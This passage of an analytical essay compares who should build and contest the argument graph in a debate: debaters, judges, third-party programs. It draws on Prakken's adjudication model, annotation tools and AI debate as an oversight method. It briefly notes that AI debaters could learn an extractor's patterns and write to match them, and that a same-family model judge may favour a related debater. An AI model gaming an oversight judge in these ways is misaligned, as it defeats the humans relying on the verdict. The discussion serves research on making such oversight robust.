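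A program has no stake in the result, but debaters can learn which patterns it detects and write to match them. If it mostly links neighbouring sentences, a speaker can get a link to N2 by quoting it and adding any sentence about depots. In a debate between AI systems, the program may also come from the same model family as a debater. Model judges are biased towards text like their own, so an extractor related to the affirmative could interpret the affirmative's half-sentences generously. Nobody seems to have tested this.

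Using several unrelated models can reduce the risk that the labels reflect one model's bias. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), a study of argument structure in different kinds of writing, had three models from independent families label each text for this reason. Each model had to write out the claim, its support and how the two connect before choosing a label, which makes it easier to tell whether the model misread the text or chose the wrong label. Models from different families may still share faults, because developers train them on much of the same text.

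### Prakken's model of a court

Courts also have someone who both manages and decides a dispute. Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, set out rules for such a dispute in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (2008). The dispute has a plaintiff, a defendant and an adjudicator, and runs in two phases.

In the argumentation phase, the parties do all the arguing. They can make a claim, ask "why?", give an argument, concede or retract. Every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other side, so the parties create the links as they speak. The adjudicator can do only four things:

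- rule a move illegal, for example because evidence arrived too late
- assign the burden of production, meaning the duty to give evidence on a disputed point
- pass
- end the phase

The parties can't speak after that. In the decision phase, the adjudicator gives arguments of her own until she ends the dispute.

The record always shows who is ahead. Leaving concessions aside, a move is "in" if every attack on it is "out", so a move that nobody has attacked is in. A move is out if at least one attack on it is in. The plaintiff is winning while the opening claim is in. After each turn by a party, the adjudicator makes any rulings, and the next turn goes to whoever is losing. A party may go back and answer an earlier move, so failing to answer becomes decisive only when the adjudicator ends the phase, whereas in policy debate failing to answer in a single speech can be decisive.

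Prakken illustrates the rules with an invented case about a sale. The plaintiff claims 500 euros under a signed contract. The defendant disputes the signature and says she was insane at the time, and a court document appears to prove her insanity. The plaintiff offers a laboratory report that the court document is forged, but the judge rules the report inadmissible because it arrived late. The plaintiff then argues that he couldn't have known about the insanity, since the defendant looked normal.

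The judge ends the argumentation phase and accepts the signature. But he rejects the plaintiff's last argument because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register. The defendant therefore wins.

If the judge had admitted the report and nothing else had changed, the insanity defence would have failed and the plaintiff would have won. The plaintiff would also have won if the judge hadn't mentioned the register, which neither party had raised. The plaintiff had no chance to reply that hardly anybody checks a register before a 500-euro sale.

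### Mediating and deciding

The judge was mediating when he excluded the report, because he was settling what could enter the record. He was adjudicating when he raised the register, because he was deciding whether an argument in the record was good enough. Prakken's rules separate these roles by letting the adjudicator argue only after the parties have finished.

The separation makes a judge's interventions easier to see. When a tournament judge supplies a missing reason, it can appear only in her notes and her explanation after the round. Prakken's adjudicator has to state the reason as an argument and attach it to the argument it defeats, so a reader can see where the judge intervened. Acceptance is less visible, because the adjudicator accepts an argument by staying silent.

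Mediation isn't neutral, though, as the excluded report shows, and a ruling on the burden of production can matter as much. In N2 the negative gives no evidence that the depot's connection is too weak. If the affirmative asks "why?" and the negative doesn't reply, N2 normally falls and A1 survives, because the side that made a claim has to support it. But the adjudicator could rule that the affirmative must show the depot can cope, since it is the side proposing to spend the money. N2 would then stand, despite the negative's silence, until the affirmative presented its argument about overnight charging.

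Prakken distinguishes this from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses a point when the evidence is balanced. The judge assigns that burden between the two phases. Other models combine these functions. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) describes a 1995 model by Freeman and Farley in which the burden of proof limits the moves a party can make and determines when the dialogue ends and who has won.

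A system of AI debates needs rules on both burdens, even if its designers don't use that term. One such rule is the instruction to presume an unchallenged claim true. Another is the rule in prover–estimator debate that the estimator wins if neither side can locate a flaw, which puts the burden on the side making the argument.

Prakken's model leaves out the hardest part of the bus debate because it allows only fully explicit arguments. Prakken says that the way people leave parts of an argument unstated deserves a separate study. Someone would have to turn the half-sentence about charging into a separate move with a target before the rules could apply to it. In *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes*, Prakken reconstructed a real Dutch civil case in the same model. A real case is a better test than an invented one, but the researcher has to decide what each statement was replying to.

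### Debaters, the judge or a third party

The best reason to let debaters build the structure is that they know what they meant, while an annotator has to guess whether the clause about overnight charging was meant to answer N2. The claim-by-claim rules of Barnes and colleagues use this knowledge at the right time, because a debater chooses the target of an objection before she sees the reply. If asked after the round, the affirmative would surely say that the clause had been an answer to N2 all along.

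Even if the affirmative meant the clause as a reply, the negative may have had no way to recognise it as one. Contributors with nothing to gain also make mistakes, as the early posts in the Naples trial of the Deliberatorium showed.

The judge has a claim to control the structure because she has to decide the debate, and a structure that she can't match to the speeches won't help her. She already takes notes, so her record takes no extra work. But if she misses an answer, the same mistake goes into the record and the verdict, and nobody else is in a position to notice. The five judges of the 2012 National Debate Tournament final published explanations showing that they read one short passage in opposite ways. A single judge would have recorded one reading, and nobody would have known that another was possible. In AI debate, the judge may also be much weaker than the debaters, which makes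 her a poor choice to reconstruct their arguments.

A third party, such as a facilitator, an annotator or a program, has no reason to favour either side but can still make errors, as the *Question Time* annotators did. A facilitator can ask speakers what they meant, but in a contest that might help one side. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) uses a program for part of this work, extracting claims, supports and attacks from a group's discussion as it deliberates. Members of a cooperative group can tell each other when the program has misread them.

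Neither the judges, the debaters nor the software should hold all five powers over the structure. Prakken's rules already divide these powers, since the parties choose the targets of their moves and the adjudicator decides what the gaps mean. The main weakness of these rules is that the parties can't contest the adjudicator's rulings.

### Objecting to a link

A debater can contest the record only if she can see it before the verdict, can object to an entry, and has someone other than her opponent rule on the objection. A tournament debater can't see the judge's notes before the verdict. She can say "we answered this" in her next speech, but she has to guess what the judge wrote.

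Several recent tools let a user see the graph and change it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) distinguishes two ways to contest an argument's strength. A user can change its base score, which is the strength it has before anyone replies, or add arguments and links. In the bus debate, the affirmative could say that N2 deserves a low score because it has no evidence, or it could say that the record left out the link from the charging clause and add it.

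*ArgLLM-App* (2026), a program that builds a graph to answer a yes-or-no question, has a slider that changes the confidence in an argument and a button that adds a supporter or an attacker. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026) describes an editor for experts who study policy documents. When the expert adds or removes a link, the program immediately recomputes every strength. When she selects a link, it shows the rule that produced the link and the model output or word-list match that the rule relied on. This makes objections much more precise. For example, a negative speaker who thinks the charging clause is no answer could point out that the link is based only on the word "depot" appearing in both places.

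Vink and colleagues are the most explicit about who may do what. Their GroundWork system has 13 operations for changing the user's working argument. The user performs 12 of them, and the model can only record suggestions.

In all of these tools, the person who objects also rules on the objection. That works for a lawyer preparing her own case, but two opposing debaters would undo each other's edits. GroundWork lets users build several working arguments from the same unchangeable extraction, so each debater could have one, and the judge would need to rule only on the links where the two differ. The judge would still have to look for mistakes that both sides were willing to leave in, though these should be less common.

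Objections can also concern the rule behind many links. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) is about letting people contest the argument model as well as a single output. If a program compares only statements in the same paragraph, the affirmative's complaint about N2 applies to every debate it processes. Developers who train models on the verdicts should care more about that fault than about one missing link. But a debater who could change the rule during a round would choose whichever rule helped her, so these complaints should probably wait until the round ends.

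### When people correct a program's graph

A right to object helps only if people use it, and the evidence on this is mixed. *MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025) tested dialogue mapping in online meetings with ten pairs of people from one university. A program based on GPT-4 summarised what each person said as a question, an idea, a pro or a con. Every pair tried two versions. In one, they arranged and linked the summaries themselves, and in the other, the program drew the map and they could edit it.

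Some corrections were useful. One participant saw that the program had labelled a point as a con when she thought it was a pro, and she asked her partner whether they had misunderstood each other. Others said it felt less confrontational to question the program's entry than to contradict a partner. A debater might likewise find it easier to say "the record is wrong" than "you are lying", for example when the affirmative disputes N3 (the claim that nobody answered the grid objection).

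When the program drew the map, only two of the 20 users pointed out inaccurate entries, and most were relaxed about its links. One said she didn't mind some errors because the map had taken so little effort. Six users said they were stricter when they built the map themselves because they felt responsible for it. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the program was, so the number of errors users missed is unknown. In seven of the ten pairs, people edited the map without discussing it, which sometimes changed a partner's work unexpectedly.

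Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a larger experiment with 410 online workers. The workers chose the themes that applied to quotations from community discussions, a simpler task than linking arguments. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. On the New York discussions, people working without help chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. People who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were presented. They didn't work faster, but they felt more confident.

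Some conclusions changed as a result. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotations, while people who saw the suggestions as text found it in 19. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels but 0.79 against labels its suggestions had influenced. A research team that makes a reference graph by correcting a program's draft will therefore probably overestimate the program's accuracy.

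The experiment doesn't show that the model's labels were worse, since the themes were open to interpretation. Unlike the paid annotators, debaters also have a stake in the result, so they will probably resist entries that hurt them. The judge is more likely to behave like the annotators. If she sees a graph in which N2 has no answer before she reads the speeches, she may well read the charging clause as a remark about the bus. She should write down her own view of the disputed passage before she looks at the graph. Showing alternatives or the model's confidence instead of a single set of suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest, might also help.

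Another model can correct the structure. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), one model builds an argument graph and a second reviews it. The reviewer found wrong types, circular links, redundant statements and statements with no link. It could block the graph for an error but could only make suggestions on matters of interpretation, and *CAF-Gen* concludes that debatable cases might still need an arbitrator. A debate would have many such cases. It can also contain statements that rightly have no link, such as N3, and a reviewer that treats these as errors could push the builder to invent links.

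### Who rules on the objection

A program that rules on objections to a graph it drew will probably repeat any misreading it made. A judge who rules on objections to her own notes at least hears the passage again, with someone explaining what to look for.

Prakken considered letting the parties attack a ruling after the adjudicator makes it, but rejected the idea because the ruling would then no longer settle anything. He treats an appeal as a new dialogue. He proposes that the parties argue about a ruling before the adjudicator makes it, using the same moves they use for everything else, and that the adjudicator settle this smaller dispute before the main one resumes. In the bus debate, the two sides would argue the question that divided the imaginary tournament judges, and both would know the ruling while they could still speak.

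This is fairer than letting a debater learn about a blank cell after the verdict, but it takes time, and the smaller dispute can have unanswered points of its own. A losing debater could object to every link to use up her opponent's time. A charge for failed objections, like the one Barnes and Christiano put on choosing where the debate goes next, would discourage delay, but it would also discourage objections from a debater who had given a real answer and wasn't sure the judge would agree.
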